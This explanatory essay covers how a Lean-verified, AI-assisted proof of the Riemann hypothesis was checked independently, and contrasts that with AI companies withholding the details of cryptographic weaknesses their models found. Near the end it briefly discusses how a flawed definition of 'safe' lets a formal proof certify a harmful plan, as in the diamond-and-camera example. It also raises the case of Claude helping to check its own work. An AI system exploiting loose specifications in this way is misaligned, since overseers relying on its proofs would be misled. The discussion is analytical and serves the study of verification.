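Debates, critiques and AI judges require someone to weigh an argument, but a computer-checked proof doesn't. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, and by the next day other people had confirmed it without reading it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Outsiders can't confirm this because the companies have withheld the details.

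### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread. His conjecture implies that a known formula for the number of primes below a given number is about as accurate as it could be.

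Someone who read one line of Alpöge's proof per second, eight hours a day, would need 590 days to finish it. Alpöge has said he released it before mastering much of the mathematics around it, so even he couldn't vouch for it the way mathematicians usually do.

### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The idea behind Lean is about a century old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the list already contains "7 is prime" and "if 7 is prime, then 7 divides 2^7 − 2", the next line may be "7 divides 2^7 − 2". Checking that a line obeys the rule doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

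Lean has a richer set of rules, but the principle is the same. A small program called the kernel checks each step against those rules and rejects any proof with a gap. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on the kind of persuasive style that misled Wen's evaluators.

The kernel also checks the last step as reliably as the first. The proof depends on about 1.48 million definitions and smaller results, so a person who misjudged one in a million of them on average would have a 77% chance of making at least one mistake.

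### What people still had to check

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people have to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0.

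That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the kernel would accept a proof, because no number meets that condition and so there is nothing to prove.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is one line long: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. (It has to exclude 1 because functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns ζ a value at 1.) Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had a chance to make the question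 easier.

People can't take this for granted with other results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of those didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who heard only that the papers came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Someone could also cheat by adding an axiom to the proof, such as the Riemann hypothesis itself. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he scanned the source files for unproved assumptions at the University of Waterloo and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched Mathlib's statement when two independent programs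 compared them.

The kernel itself could be faulty. In August 2026, Lean's chief developer wrote about a bug that could have let Lean accept a false proof. People therefore also checked the Riemann proof with several programs that other programmers had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound. Agreement between these programs is much better evidence than agreement between copies of one language model, because a bug in one program is unlikely to appear in the others.

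Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files and instructions. The fastest checker took under four minutes on 64 processor threads but needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have, though many universities could provide it. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile an earlier AI-written proof of 13 million lines, and could finish only after Anthropic lent him a larger machine.

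Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped find. This would be worrying if everyone had to rely on Claude's report of the result, but the scripts and files are public, and dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same output. Anyone who ran a checker without Claude would have exposed a false report.

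### Knowing that it is true

Believing a formally verified result can still be deference. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them. Most people who believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true haven't run a checker themselves and are relying on those who did. But they aren't relying on Claude, and they would have the same reason to believe the result if Claude were usually wrong about mathematics.

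Mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, which they can't learn from the kernel. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at a line per second. Rubinstein checked that it proves exactly the same statements, and six kernels accepted it. So the length of the first version is a poor guide to how hard the proof will eventually be to understand.

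### Weaknesses that nobody will name

Encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, and the RSA system depends on the difficulty of recovering the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but people trust such systems because experts have attacked them for decades without success.

In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so people had taken too much reassurance from a long record of failed attacks. The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum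 computers. They didn't name the affected algorithms or explain their methods.

Outsiders have every kind of evidence that Goldman lists for choosing between experts except the most direct one, the argument itself. The experts agree. On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting classified systems, said with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid.

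Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. By Goldman's test for independent sources, the British confirmation adds much only if British cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves, and the public doesn't know whether they did. The American agencies consulted the companies in reaching their view that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

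The companies have an interest in making their models look powerful, but both are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They would hardly do that for publicity alone. Their models' public results also make the claim more believable, since a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may well be able to find a flaw in a cipher. But those results show only that such a discovery is plausible. Three of the papers in OpenAI's October release had a sign error, which people could find because the papers were public.

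Outside experts have had to guess at the rest. On 3 December Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This offered little reassurance, because the people who had the evidence were withholding it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects other clues. One cryptographer inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the attack might affect widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Another had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

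### The case for secrecy

Publishing the attack would let everyone check it, but it would also let criminals and hostile governments use it before organisations replaced the vulnerable systems. Even if they knew only the name of the algorithm, they would know where to look. Publishing the Riemann proof, by contrast, harmed nobody. The companies say they look for such flaws before releasing a model so that defenders have time to act. They also say that laboratories in other countries could make the same discoveries.

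A blind test could sometimes confirm an attack without revealing how it works. An outsider could create a new pair of keys, publish one, and ask the company to work out the other. But the test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack was practical. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes roughly 2^128 steps. A secret method that needed 2^100 would be 268 million times faster and would alarm cryptographers, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years to finish. Nobody could demonstrate such an attack at full scale, so an expert would have to read the method, and the company would have to share it.

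Soghoian argues that more cryptographers should be briefed and allowed to speak. His main worry is that organisations will panic and rush the change to new encryption, which could cost more and take important systems offline. Organisations have conflicting guidance on how fast to move. The NSA has told operators of the most sensitive US networks to accelerate immediately, while Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Knowing which algorithms were weak would help an organisation decide what to replace first. As with the source code of DNA software in court, one possible compromise is for independent experts to examine the secret and report on it. The public would still defer, but to experts who had seen the argument and had no stake in it.

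Access may instead narrow. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who say the agency is considering sweeping limits on such research by AI companies. According to Soghoian, the proposed rules include security clearances and an NSA "first look" at findings. Such rules would leave fewer people able to check the next discovery.

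### Is the plan safe?

The answers to most questions people ask AI systems can't be checked the way the Riemann proof was, even if nobody keeps anything secret. One reason is that a precise claim may have no known proof. The claim that no fast method can factor large numbers is easy to state formally, but proving it would also settle P versus NP, a major open problem in mathematics.

More often, nobody can state the question precisely. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line because Mathlib already defines every term in it. Even in mathematics, the necessary definitions don't always exist already. Buzzard describes a formal statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks.

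Suppose a company asks an AI whether its plan for running a power station is safe. A formal statement of safety would have to define what counts as harm, to whom, over how many years, and how much risk is acceptable. It would also need a description of the station, its staff, the weather and anyone who might attack it. The kernel could confirm that no unacceptable harm follows from that description, but not that the description fits the real station. This problem doesn't arise for the zeta function, because its definition specifies it completely. Programmers can prove narrower things, such as that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, because those depend mostly on the program's code.

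A successful proof is also less reassuring when the definitions are in doubt. In another project, an AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked all of them, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the system proved the theorem. A mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false. But if a definition of safety leaves out a kind of harm, a plan becomes easier to prove safe. In the thought experiment about the diamond, an owner who defined "safe" as "the camera shows a diamond" could get a flawless proof for a plan that lets the thief in.
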